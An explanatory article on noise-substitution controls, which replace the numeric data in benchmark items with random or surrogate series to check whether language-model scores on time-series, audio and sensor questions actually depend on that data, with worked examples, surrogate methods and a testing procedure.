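# Noise-substitution controls: checking whether language-model benchmark scores depend on the input data

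## What the control tests

A noise-substitution control tests whether a language model's score on a benchmark depends on the numbers it is given, such as sensor readings, when it answers questions about them. The tester replaces the numbers with random values, leaves the rest of each question unchanged, runs the same model again and compares the two scores. The score should fall if the model was using the numbers and stay roughly the same if it wasn't. Merzouki, Izquierdo and colleagues (2026) call this a "noise-substitution check" in *FactoryBench*, a benchmark of questions about recordings from industrial robots. Other researchers run much the same test under other names.

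Testers need a control like this because they can't tell from a correct answer alone how the model reached it. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) lists three things a correct answer may depend on: the shape of the series over time, coarse numerical facts such as its overall level, or cues outside the series.

### One item, three ways to get it right

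Take an invented example. A sensor on a robot arm measures the vertical force at the tool, in newtons, ten times a second:

2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 2.1, 2.3, 2.2, 14.8, 9.6, 4.1, 2.4, 2.2, 2.1

The question is "What happened to the arm during this recording?", with four options: (A) the load stayed steady, (B) the tool hit something once, (C) the force built up gradually, (D) the arm vibrated throughout. The stored answer is B.

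All of this together is one *item*. The twelve numbers are its *context data*, and B is its *gold answer*, the answer the benchmark's makers stored as correct. Real items contain more than this. A *FactoryBench* prompt opens with a sentence describing the robot, may then list the phases of its task and spell out the abbreviated channel names, and then gives the series, the question and any options. The series usually has between 32 and 64 time steps, with about 30 channels for most question types. The surrounding text can reveal the answer, so when the question is which robot produced the data, the makers leave out the sentence that names the robot.

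A model can arrive at B by reading the data. The force stays near 2 newtons, jumps to 14.8 and returns to normal within half a second, which is consistent with a single knock.

The model can also choose B without the numbers. The words "What happened" suggest that something did, which counts against A. If collisions are the most common fault in the benchmark, B is a good guess before the model sees any readings. A *question prior* is anything that lets a model beat random guessing without the context data, such as the question's wording, the answer options, answer frequencies, or general knowledge about robots. Even without a question prior, a model guessing at random will pick B one time in four.

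Now replace the numbers:

5.1, −0.7, 8.3, 2.6, 4.4, 11.0, 1.5, −3.6, 6.0, 3.9, 7.7, 1.9

This is *noise substitution*. The question, the options and the gold answer B are unchanged, but the isolated spike is gone. In this example the new values are *matched noise*, which shares chosen statistics with the data it replaces, here the mean (4.0) and the standard deviation (3.9). A model that had relied only on the average force would therefore still have that cue.

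Chen and colleagues write an item as a triple (x, q, y), where x is the series, q is the question and the rest of the prompt, and y is the gold answer. The tester replaces x with T(x), gives the model T(x) and q, and marks the response against the original y.

A model that guesses will still score one in four on items like this. A model that relies on a question prior should also score as before, because nothing it relied on has changed. A model that reads the data will fall to one in four if the noise makes no sense to it and it guesses. But the replaced series arguably shows an arm that vibrated throughout, so a careful reader would choose D, which the marking scheme counts as wrong. A model that reads well can therefore score below chance. If the model answered B again, it would be giving what Chen and colleagues call a *stale answer*, a response that matches the gold answer although the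 substituted data now imply another. A model that normally reads the data may also fall back on a question prior when the data look meaningless, in which case the drop in its score understates how much it depends on the numbers.

A *surviving cue* is information about the answer that remains in the item after the tester has replaced the numbers, such as a phrase in an option that hints at the answer or a column of labels that the tester did not randomise. A *text-only run* removes the context data instead of replacing them, and keeps the question and the options.

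### A scale on which guessing is zero

"One time in four" is the *chance level* of a four-option question: the expected score of random guessing in that answer format. Other formats have other chance levels, so raw scores from a mixed benchmark do not average sensibly. The usual repair, and the one *FactoryBench* uses for every format except free text, is the *chance-corrected score*

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - E}{1 - E},$$

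where s is the raw score and E the chance level. Guessing comes out at 0 on average and a perfect answer at 1.

For a four-option question, E = 1/4, so a correct answer scores (1 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 1 and a wrong one scores (0 − 1/4)/(3/4) = −1/3. One right answer and three wrong ones, the expected result of guessing, average to zero. For an item with four true/false statements worth a quarter of a point each, guessing gets half of them right on average, so E = 1/2 and the formula reduces to 2s − 1. Raw scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 become −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A raw average of 0.5 therefore becomes 1/3 on the four-option questions and 0 on the true/false ones. The lowest possible score also differs (−1/3 against −1), so a negative average needs careful interpretation when a benchmark mixes formats.

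Corrected scores also make the three routes easy to add up. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 four-option items right by reading, gets 20 right from a question prior and guesses at the other 50. The expected number right is 30 + 20 + 12.5 = 62.5, and the formula corrects the score of 0.625 to 0.50, the share of items on which the model did not guess. After substitution, if the model guesses wherever it used to read, the expected number right is 20 + 20 = 40. That corrects to 0.20, and the fall of 0.30 equals the share of items the model had got right by reading.

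This result depends on the assumption about guessing. If the noise instead leads the model to a wrong option on all 30 of those items, the corrected score falls to 0.10 and the drop overstates the share of answers that came from the data. If the model falls back on a prior that is right half the time, the score falls only to 0.30 and the drop understates that share. Real models' items don't divide this neatly, but the example shows why the drop is not simply the percentage of answers that came from the data.

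E depends on an assumption about how the guesser guesses. That assumption is fairly safe for multiple choice. A model that always picks the most common option may beat 1/4, but it is then using a question prior, as defined above. Numerical answers make the assumption harder to choose. *FactoryBench* gives full marks for a prediction within one twelfth of the sensor's usual range and half marks within two twelfths, so a guess spread evenly over the range scores about 1/6 + ½ × 1/6 = 1/4. But a robot's joints a moment from now will be close to where they are already, so a sensible guesser would not guess evenly and can score above zero after correction. On one type of trajectory question, a plain linear regression scored +37.2% after correction, and *FactoryBench* concedes that its margin there is probably too generous.

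The correction does not address *floor effects*. A model that scored at chance on the original items has no above-chance performance to lose, so an unchanged result is almost uninformative.

### One model on one set of items

It is tempting to report the outcome as a fact about the benchmark: "these questions pass the noise test". The measurement does not support that, because the score that moves or stays put belongs to a particular model. Chen and colleagues ran four systems built for questions about time series on identical items, with the original series and again with random draws matched to each series' mean and standard deviation. These are their accuracies, in per cent, on questions about which decision to take and on questions comparing two or more series:

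| System | Decisions, original | Decisions, noise | Comparisons, original | Comparisons, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 43.4 | 21.1 | 58.8 | 59.4 |
| ChatTS | 26.1 | 24.6 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| Time-MQA | 26.2 | 20.6 | 46.8 | 47.6 |
| TimeOmni-VL | 49.7 | 30.9 | 53.0 | 44.7 |

Testing only TimeOmni-1 would suggest that the decision questions depend heavily on the data and the comparison questions do not, while testing only ChatTS would suggest roughly the opposite. ChatTS may have been scoring too low on the decision questions for noise to make much difference, since 26% is about what guessing would score if there are four options. The numbers in those questions still matter, because replacing them with noise halves TimeOmni-1's score.

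Models also differ in how well they can answer from the wording alone. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the sound from one set of questions about audio clips and got accuracies from 28.1% to 60.9% depending on the model, where chance is 25%. A result should therefore name both the model and the item set.

### Earlier tests that withheld part of the input

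Before benchmarks of sensor data existed, researchers working on images and text suspected that scores might not depend on the input data. They tested this by withholding part of the input and measuring the score.

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) tested models without the picture. The best question-only network scored 50.39%, compared with 57.75% for the version given the image and 29.66% for answering "yes" to everything. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) identified some of the reasons. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". "Yes" was correct for 87% of questions beginning "Do you see a", because people had written the questions while looking at the picture and seldom asked about things that were not there. For as many questions as they could,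 the researchers added a similar picture with a different answer, so that a model using only the question would get at least one of the pair wrong. A question-only model that scored 48.21% on the old questions scored 41.40% on the balanced set.

Natural language inference had the same problem. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, withheld the premise, which should make the task impossible. A simple text classifier still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Crowd workers had written a hypothesis for each label, and they tended to use words like "nobody" and "no" in contradictions. Poliak,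 Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, withheld the premise on ten datasets. Their model reached 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested models that answer questions about a passage, withholding the passage and the question in turn. On stories from children's books with a verb missing from the last sentence, one model scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text from the passage, the score fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the real passage. Their method is also the closest precedent for noise substitution. Where a model had to pick its answer out of the passage, they replaced the passage with random gibberish and scattered the candidate answers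 through it.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build a partial-input baseline. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, then train a new model from scratch on what is left and test it. This measures what a learner could extract from the wording alone, but it is little evidence of what a model with the full input does. Noise substitution instead keeps the existing model and changes only the test data.

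In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on full pairs, which scored 91%. They then took test examples that a baseline could get right from shallow cues, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For five of the six possible label changes, the full model gave the new answer 76% to 90% of the time. For the sixth, from "leaves it open" to "implies", it did so 42% of the time. The full model therefore mostly used the premise, even though its training data was full of cues that gave away the answer without it. The test could show this because each rewritten premise had a definite new answer, which random numbers usually do not.

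## Choosing the noise

Any noise used to replace a series preserves some property of the original, as the matched noise in the robot-arm example preserved the average force. A model that relies on that property will score as well as before, so the test can't detect that reliance.

Physicists have studied this choice since the early 1990s for a different purpose. In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) examined whether irregular recordings such as brain waves and sunspot counts had nonlinear structure or could be explained more simply. They stated the simpler explanation as a null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject. They then generated random series that fitted it, called *surrogate data*, and computed a statistic, such as a forecasting error, for the real series and for each surrogate. A real value far outside the surrogates' range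 counted against the null hypothesis. The surrogates shared certain properties with the data and were otherwise random, so choosing those properties meant choosing the null hypothesis.

In a benchmark, the model's score replaces the forecasting error, and the null hypothesis is that the model uses nothing in the numbers beyond what the noise preserves. A drop in the score is evidence against this hypothesis, while an unchanged score is consistent with it. The model could still rely heavily on what the noise preserves when the score doesn't change.

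The series 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 illustrates how the replacements differ. Its mean *m* is 13.5 and its population standard deviation *s* is √5.25, about 2.29. Suppose a benchmark has three items about this series: whether it has a rising trend (yes), whether its mean is above 12 (yes), and how large its spread is (a standard deviation of 2.29).

### Independent draws and shuffles

The simplest matched noise draws each value separately from a Gaussian distribution with the series' own mean and standard deviation:

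$$x'_t = m + s\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

This destroys the order of the data and so removes the trend. It preserves the mean and spread only approximately, because both vary from one set of eight draws to the next. The mean of a set varies around 13.5 with a standard deviation of 2.29/√8 ≈ 0.81, so it stays above 12 in about 97% of sets. The standard deviation within a set falls between roughly 1.5 and 2.6 two-thirds of the time. About one set in twenty will still, by chance, have a correlation with time above 0.62, which a reader could fairly call a rise.

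Chen and colleagues draw their noise this way and don't correct the mismatch. For an exact match, a tester can subtract the draws' own mean, divide by their standard deviation, then multiply by *s* and add *m*. In *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, Theiler and Prichard call surrogates sampled from a fitted model *typical realisations* and those that have the required statistics exactly *constrained realisations*. The difference matters most for short series.

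Shuffling is a constrained realisation that needs no model. The tester puts the original values in a random order π:

$$x'_t = x_{\pi(t)}, \qquad \text{for example } 14, 10, 17, 12, 15, 11, 16, 13.$$

Shuffling changes only the order of the values, so their mean, spread, minimum, maximum and number of decimal places stay the same. Theiler and colleagues mention an early use on stock-market returns, where the null hypothesis was that the returns had no structure in time.

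Shuffling is therefore a weak control for questions about single events. In the robot-arm recording described earlier, the force jumped from about 2 newtons to 14.8. A shuffled copy still contains the 14.8-newton reading, so a model could reasonably answer that the tool hit something.

### Random walks

Independent draws and shuffles both jump about in a way that most physical quantities don't. A robot's joint can't be at one end of its range and then at the other a tenth of a second later. A random walk is smoother, because each value is the previous one plus a random step:

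$$x'_0 = x_0, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t.$$

A random walk keeps the first value and discards the rest. Its steps are independent, so their variances add, and after *t* steps the walk has a standard deviation of σ√t around its starting point, where σ is the standard deviation of each step.

This makes σ important. With σ = 0.5, the last value in a 64-step window will typically lie about 0.5 × √63 ≈ 4 units from the first. That is more than half a turn for a joint angle in radians, but a negligible change for a force of several hundred newtons. *FactoryBench* uses a single σ for all channels, which will be far too large for some and negligible for others. Setting σ for each channel from the size of its real steps is better.

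The steps in the worked series are all exactly +1, so their standard deviation is zero, and using that for σ would give a flat line. The root-mean-square step, which is 1, avoids this. Walks with σ = 1 start at 10 and vary around 10, so their mean exceeds 12 only about 9% of the time. Their spread is about 1.1, half the original. However, a random walk is a poor way to remove a trend, because it often introduces another. Pooled over many such walks, straight-line fits account for 62% of the squared variation, compared with 14% for independent draws, and half of the fitted lines slope upwards, as the original series does.

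Theiler and colleagues describe a version that pulls each value back towards the mean, which stops the spread from growing:

$$x'_t = m(1-a) + a\,x'_{t-1} + s\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where *a* is the correlation between neighbouring values. For the worked series *a* is 0.625. With a first value drawn from the matched Gaussian, the mean stays above 12 in about 85% of cases, and the spread comes out at around 1.8. This is often a better choice than a plain random walk for sensors that hover around a fixed level.

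### Noise with the same power spectrum

The *power spectrum* of a series records how much of its variation happens at each frequency, from slow swings to quick jitter. Phase-randomised surrogates keep it exactly. The tester applies a Fourier transform, which splits the series into waves, each with a size and a phase (its position in time). The tester keeps every size, replaces the phases with random ones and transforms back. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, express these steps as a single formula, equivalent to

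$$x'_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} |X_k| \exp\!\left(i\left[\varphi_k + \frac{2\pi k t}{N}\right]\right),$$

where *N* is the number of values, |X_k| is the size that the transform gives for wave *k*, and φ_k is its new phase. The phases have to come in mirrored pairs, or the output will contain imaginary numbers, and the zero-frequency term has to stay as it was because it holds the mean. One surrogate of the worked series is

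12.95, 10.77, 13.36, 17.67, 16.47, 12.79, 13.23, 10.78.

The new series has the same mean (13.5) and standard deviation (2.29) as the original. According to *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, the method exactly preserves the sample mean, the sample variance and the circular autocorrelation, which is the correlation of the series with a delayed copy of itself that wraps round from the end to the beginning. It does not preserve the set of values, which drifts towards a Gaussian distribution. The highest value is now 17.67, while the original never went above 17.

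The method treats the data as a loop, so in the worked series 17 is followed by a sudden drop to 10. Randomizing the phases spreads that drop across the whole surrogate as jitter. Schreiber and Schmitz measure the mismatch as the squared difference between the first and last values, divided by the total squared deviation from the mean. The mismatch was 0.45% in an example where they could see the damage, and it is 49/42, or 117%, for this series. They usually fix the problem by cutting the series to a stretch whose ends match, but a steady ramp has no such stretch.

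*A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) makes a related criticism, that the classical surrogates, including shuffled ones, are "stationarized" copies of the data, without its drift. Removing the drift is useful for testing whether the drift matters, but in other tests the tester may prefer to keep it so that the data still look plausible. Small-shuffle surrogates, which *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes as a variant of shuffling for data with trends, move values only short distances.

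*Amplitude-adjusted* surrogates keep the original values as well as, approximately, the spectrum. Theiler and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Draw Gaussian numbers and reorder them so that their ranks follow the data, with the smallest number where the smallest reading was, and so on.
2. Randomise the phases of this Gaussian series.
3. Reorder the original readings so that their ranks follow the result.

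Applying just the last step to the surrogate above gives 13, 10, 15, 17, 16, 12, 14, 11. These are the original eight values in an order that still has some of the slow swing.

When a series is short and strongly correlated, the procedure makes its spectrum too flat. Schreiber and Schmitz show in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* that this can produce false detections. Their improved method restores the correct wave sizes, then the correct values, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

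The methods above treat each channel separately. Sensor benchmarks often include dozens of channels, and the correct answer may depend on the correlations between them. Adding the same random phase to every channel at a given frequency preserves those correlations, which independent random phases would destroy. *Unified functional network and nonlinear time series analysis for complex systems science* (2015) presents a Python package that, at the time, could generate the single-channel surrogates but not ones that preserved correlations between channels.

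### Real series, constants and zeros

A tester can avoid artificial data by replacing an item's series with series from another item, which Chen and colleagues call a swap. They match the donor item on source dataset, task type, domain and number of series, and they choose it without looking at the receiving item's gold answer or any model's output. The swapped data are as realistic as the originals but have no connection to the item that receives them.

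But the donor series has its own answers, and some may match the original's. If the donor is 31, 29, 30, 24, 22, 23, 17, 16, the trend is now falling and the spread is 5.34, but the mean is 24, still above 12. How closely the donor should resemble the original depends on what is being tested. *Semantics or Structure?* (2026) makes this choice explicit for forecasting models that receive text alongside numbers. One substitute is text from another row in the same domain, which breaks only the match with the original row. Another is text from a different domain, which also breaks the match of topic.

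A constant substitution replaces every value with the mean, so the input here becomes 13.5 repeated eight times. This keeps the level but removes all variation. Replacing every value with zero also removes the level, leaving only the length and layout.

The table shows what happens to the three answers. "Lost" means the old answer no longer follows from the numbers, except by luck.

| Replacement | Rising trend | Mean above 12 | Spread of 2.29 |
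|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian draws | lost | kept in about 97% of cases | roughly kept |
| Gaussian draws, rescaled to match exactly | lost | kept | kept |
| Shuffle | lost | kept | kept |
| Random walk from 10, σ = 1 | lost, but false trends are common | lost in about 91% of cases | lost (about 1.1) |
| Phase-randomised | lost | kept | kept |
| Amplitude-adjusted | lost | kept | kept |
| Swap | depends on the donor | depends on the donor | depends on the donor |
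| Constant at the mean | lost | kept | lost (0) |
| Zeros | lost | lost | lost |

Zeros are the only entry that reliably removes all three answers, but they aren't neutral. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of time series to check explanations of what classifiers rely on, and found that the replacements worked much better for some classes than for others. They suspect that a classifier can learn to associate a value such as zero with one class, so that inserting it strengthens the prediction it was supposed to disrupt. Something similar could easily happen with a language model, because a column of zeros looks like readings from a switched-off machine or a failed sensor, and "sensor failure" may be one of the options.

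### Too loose and too close

Loosely matched noise tends to look abnormal. The same problem affects a standard test of which inputs a model relies on. The tester shuffles one column of a table between rows and records how much the model's error grows. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that shuffling can create retired children, or people who graduated from high school before they were born. The model has to extrapolate to cases unlike any it has seen, so its errors there are a poor guide to which inputs it normally uses. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) used simple examples to show how misleading the results can be.

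Sensor data have the same kind of internal consistency. If a tester draws joint positions and joint velocities independently, the position may jump across its range while the velocity stays near zero. A model may then score badly because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost information it needed.

Abnormal-looking noise is especially a problem when the question is whether the machine has a fault, because the noise looks like evidence of one. A model that reads the noise and reports a fault each time will be marked right on every item with a faulty machine and wrong on the rest. The change in score will then depend largely on the share of items with faulty machines.

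The more closely a surrogate matches the original data, the more plausible it is, but the more likely it is to preserve the answer. Schreiber and Schmitz describe a series full of sudden bursts, generated by cubing a slowly varying random signal. Surrogates with the same values and the same autocorrelation show the same kind of bursts. If an item asked "does this signal come in bursts?", the correct answer would be the same for the most closely matched surrogate in the catalogue.

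When a series is very short, a method that perfectly matches its values and power spectrum can return the original data. Rotating the worked series (for example, to 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 10, 11, 12) or reversing and rotating it gives sixteen orderings, including the original. All of them have the same values and power spectrum. Taking a different stretch of the same recording carries a similar risk. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* warns that surrogates made from slightly shifted copies can resemble the original so closely that the test misses a real difference.

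The features that make a recording look real often include ones the question is about, and the noise can't both keep and remove them. This conflict has no general solution, so the tester has to decide which features are evidence for the answer and which are only background.

### Adding noise in steps

Instead of replacing the data outright, a tester can add noise in increasing amounts and follow the score down. Audio researchers do this with the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels:

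$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}},$$

where *P* is power. At 20 dB the noise has a tenth of the signal's amplitude, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the noise is ten times as large.

In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) added white noise at 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 dB to the clips in several sets of questions about audio. The performance of the two models they tested, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, held steady down to 0 dB and then fell steeply. If the researchers had tested only at 0 dB, they might have concluded that the models barely used the sound.

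The worked series shows why so much noise can do so little. Take its variance, 5.25, as the signal power, since the offset of 13.5 has nothing to do with its shape. Adding Gaussian noise at the same five levels gives:

| SNR (dB) | Standard deviation of the noise | Fitted line still rises | Mean still above 12 | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | nearly always | nearly always | 2.3 |
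| 10 | 0.72 | nearly always | nearly always | 2.4 |
| 0 | 2.29 | 99.8% | 97% | 3.1 |
| −10 | 7.25 | 81% | 72% | 7.2 |
| −20 | 22.9 | 61% | 57% | 21.6 |

At 0 dB, a straight line fitted to the eight values still almost always slopes upwards, because the fit averages the noise away. A model that correctly answers a question about the trend may therefore be reading the data very well. But the spread of the values is already wrong at this noise level, so the score on a mixed set of questions will fall in stages as noise increases, at levels that depend on both the questions and the model.

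Added noise also inflates the values. At −20 dB the worked series could easily run from −20 to 50, which looks bizarre in its own right. A blend avoids that:

$$x'_t = m + \sqrt{1-w}\,(x_t - m) + \sqrt{w}\,s\,\varepsilon_t.$$

As *w* goes from 0 to 1, the data change gradually from the original to Gaussian matched noise, while their mean and spread stay about the same.

Masking is another way to vary the size of the change. Mousavi and colleagues silenced between 20% and 100% of each clip, in chunks spread throughout. Both models were stable up to 60% and failed at higher ratios. Any part of the clip contains much of what is needed to answer a question such as which animal is calling, so silencing half of it may remove very little evidence. If the question is about one brief event, the same mask might hide all of the relevant audio or none of it.

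### From the question to the noise

The tester should identify the quantity that determines the gold answer, then choose noise that randomises it and leaves as much else as possible unchanged.

If the answer depends on order, such as a trend or the time of an event, shuffling is enough. Phase randomisation produces a smoother, more natural-looking series, provided the ends of the original roughly match. If the answer depends on the level, none of the mean-matched replacements will work. The tester can instead keep the shape and change the level by subtracting the series' mean and adding the mean of another item's series. With a new mean of 8.5, the worked series becomes 5, 6, ..., 12, and the answer to "is the mean above 12?" changes while the trend and spread stay the same. For a question about spread, the tester can stretch or shrink the deviations from the mean by a random factor. If the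 answer depends on how two channels move together, randomising each one separately removes the relation but leaves each channel plausible by itself.

For machine faults, the right noise depends on the kind of fault. *FactoryBench* groups its faults by where they appear in a recording. A wrongly configured payload biases every torque reading, so Gaussian draws with the same mean may preserve nearly all the evidence. A collision is a brief spike, which shuffling moves but doesn't remove, so Gaussian draws are better here. Shuffling does remove a slow upward drift in torque, but a random walk might well produce a similar one.

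The noise is worth checking before running any model. *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity* gives this advice in its title, and for a benchmark it means recomputing the correct answers from the substituted numbers. Chen and colleagues did this for questions comparing two or more series, wherever the new answer followed exactly from the data. The correct answer changed for 6.7% of these questions under shuffling, 13.4% under Gaussian noise, 50.4% under swaps, 76.1% under constants and 97.8% under zeros. One of the questions asks which of two series has the larger amplitude, defined as maximum minus minimum, which shuffling cannot change. Across all the recomputed questions, a model that read the Gaussian noise perfectly would still have matched the original gold answer 87% of the time.

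Sometimes the tester cannot recompute the answer, because nobody can say what fault random numbers represent. The tester can then run two or more replacements that preserve different properties of the data, as *Lotus* (2026) does with shuffling, Gaussian noise and zeros. If the score holds under shuffling but falls under zeros, the model was most likely using the values but not their order.

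## Building the substituted items

Replacing the original data with the chosen noise is easy to get wrong. If some of the original data stay in the item, the model can still use them to answer. If the tester accidentally changes something else, such as the number of decimal places, the score may fall for a reason unrelated to the data.

### The procedure

1. Copy the item and keep the original.
2. Find every place where the data appear. Most of them will be in a table of readings, but there may be more in the answer options, the question, a plot or an attached file.
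3. Replace those values with noise. Do this in the stored numbers and not in the finished prompt, because models receive data in different forms. Of the four systems that Chen and colleagues tested, two read the series as text, one sees it as an image and one has a separate encoder for it.
4. Leave everything else identical, including the units, the instructions and the order of the options. Compare the two versions line by line to make sure.
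5. Write the new numbers in the old format. If the real readings look like 31.4 and the noise looks like 31.41720936, the model can tell them apart at a glance, and the prompt gets much longer.
6. Store the random seed, and preferably the finished item too, since a later version of the software may produce different numbers from the same seed.
7. Repeat with several draws of noise.
8. Run both versions with the same model version, prompt template, sampling settings, answer parser and scoring rule.

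In pseudocode:

```
for item in benchmark:
    save(item, run(item))                     # original
    for draw in 1 to 5:
        new = copy(item)
        for series in find_data(item):        # table, options, files...
            seed  = stable_hash(item.id, series.id, draw)
            noise = make_noise(series.values, seed)
            new[series] = format_like(series, noise)
        check_only_data_changed(item, new)
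        save(new, run(new))
```

The choice of five noise draws is arbitrary, but one is too few. A single draw may happen to support the gold answer or resemble a severe fault, and the tester can't tell how much the score depends on the draw without trying others. Every model should get the same draws.

*EIDOS* (2026), which tests a forecasting model on noisy inputs, sensibly fixes the seed at 42 so that results at different noise levels are comparable. But if a tester resets the generator to 42 for each channel, every channel will get the same random sequence, only shifted and stretched. The channels will then rise and fall together, a very conspicuous pattern in what should be noise. The pseudocode avoids this by making a separate seed for each series.

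Noise also prompts unusual answers that parsers can misread. A model might write "A definite answer isn't possible from these readings", and a crude parser would record that as option A. It's better to count such responses as wrong and report how many there were. When Chen and colleagues compared two versions of one system, they kept unreadable answers in the total. Dropping them can badly distort the result. For example, a model that declines 80 of 100 items and gets 10 of the other 20 right would score 50% instead of 10%.

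### Cues that survive

Here is an invented item about a pump. The gold answer is B.

> The data come from a cooling pump rated at 60 litres a minute. Its inlet filter is overdue for cleaning.
>
> | Time | Flow (L/min) | Filter pressure drop (kPa) | Alarm code |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | 09:00:00 | 31.4 | 48.2 | 0 |
> | 09:00:10 | 29.8 | 51.0 | 0 |
> | 09:00:20 | 27.1 | 55.7 | 2 |
> | 09:00:21 | 26.9 | 56.3 | 2 |
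> | 09:00:22 | 26.6 | 56.9 | 2 |
>
> The flow averaged 28.4 litres a minute. What is wrong with the pump, and what are the next three flow readings?
>
> (A) Nothing: 59.8, 60.1, 60.0
> (B) Blocked filter: 26.2, 25.9, 25.5
> (C) Worn bearing: 58.7, 60.9, 57.6
> (D) Leak after the pump: 71.3, 72.0, 72.4

Suppose the tester replaces the flow and pressure columns with a random walk that starts from the first reading. Almost everything a model needs is still there:

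| Surviving cue | How it points to B | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete labels | The alarm code changes from 0 to 2, which may well mean low flow | Replace this column too |
| Channel names | A filter column suggests that the filter matters | Use neutral names |
| Timestamps | The logger speeds up when an alarm starts, which counts against A | Space the rows evenly |
| Series length | The recording ends after five rows because the pump shut down, while healthy recordings run for sixty | Cut all series to one length |
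| Unchanged first value | A flow of 31.4 is about half the rated flow | Replace the first value |
| Equipment description | The filter is overdue for cleaning | Leave it and record it |
| Data in the options | Only B has readings close to the quoted average | Replace these as well |
| Summary number in the question | 28.4 is less than half the rated flow | Recompute it from the noise |

Some of these fixes, such as neutral channel names, change more than the numbers. The tester has to apply them to the original item as well, or the two versions will differ in more than their data. The equipment description is a legitimate part of the question, because a real engineer would want to know about the filter. The tester should keep it but remember that it can support a correct answer without the readings.

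Recomputing the average helps only if the noise also changes the level, because the low flow is most of the evidence for B.

Real benchmarks contain many of the same cues. Testers are probably most likely to miss a column of labels that looks like data, and *FactoryBench* left such labels in place when it ran its check. *ARFBench* (2026), a benchmark about software incidents, asks which channel is anomalous and names the channels in the options. A model might reasonably choose "error rate" over "disk space" without using the data from either channel. The benchmark also asks when the anomaly started, and the correct answer is the timestamp nearest the start. If incidents tended to fall in the middle of such a benchmark's recordings, the middle timestamp would be a good guess regardless of the data.

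Timestamps can identify the machine that produced a recording. *FactoryBench* thins its recordings to about ten rows a second, and each row keeps the timestamp of the nearest original reading. One of its robots recorded 125 readings a second, or one every 8 milliseconds, so the gaps between rows are multiples of 8 milliseconds, such as 96 or 104. A recording made at 100 readings a second can have gaps of exactly 100 milliseconds. A model asked which robot produced the data could in principle identify it from the timestamps alone.

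If a prompt includes calendar dates, the model may recall the data from training instead of forecasting it. The forecasting prompts in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) give the variable's name, unit and subject area and the exact dates to predict, such as the gasoline price in dollars per gallon from 1 to 15 September 2024. A model trained on text from after those dates may have learned roughly what gasoline cost.

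A model can use the length of a series as a cue whenever length varies with the answer. *FactoryBench* picks the length of each window at random, partly to stop models from exploiting it. It also sets a minimum length for faults that build up slowly, so a very short window may still be slight evidence against those faults.

### How duration gave away sentences in brain recordings

*What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that length alone can produce a high score. The paper studies systems designed to recover speech from the brain activity of people listening to it. Its main dataset contains 56 hours of recordings from 27 people, made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain.

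They first trained a model to convert the recordings into input for Whisper, a speech recognition model, and to rank the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sentence. Each input covered one sentence. Because sentences differ in length, the researchers padded the recordings to a common length and marked which time steps were real. They then replaced the recordings with Gaussian noise of the same duration, and later repeated the test with windows of exactly three seconds. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the correct token came first:

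| Input | Real MEG | Gaussian noise | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences, varying length | 90.6 | 66.3 | 0.8 |
| Fixed three-second windows | 5.10 | 1.53 | 0.05 |

The noise carried no information about the sentence except its duration, which the padding and markers revealed to the model. Fixed three-second windows removed this cue and nearly all of the noise score. The score on real recordings fell almost as far, but some of that fall may be because a three-second window also captures less brain activity than the full recording for a long sentence.

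Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining 1.53% as near the random baseline. It is small, but about thirty times that baseline, so some other cue may have remained. The model may, for example, have learned which tokens are common.

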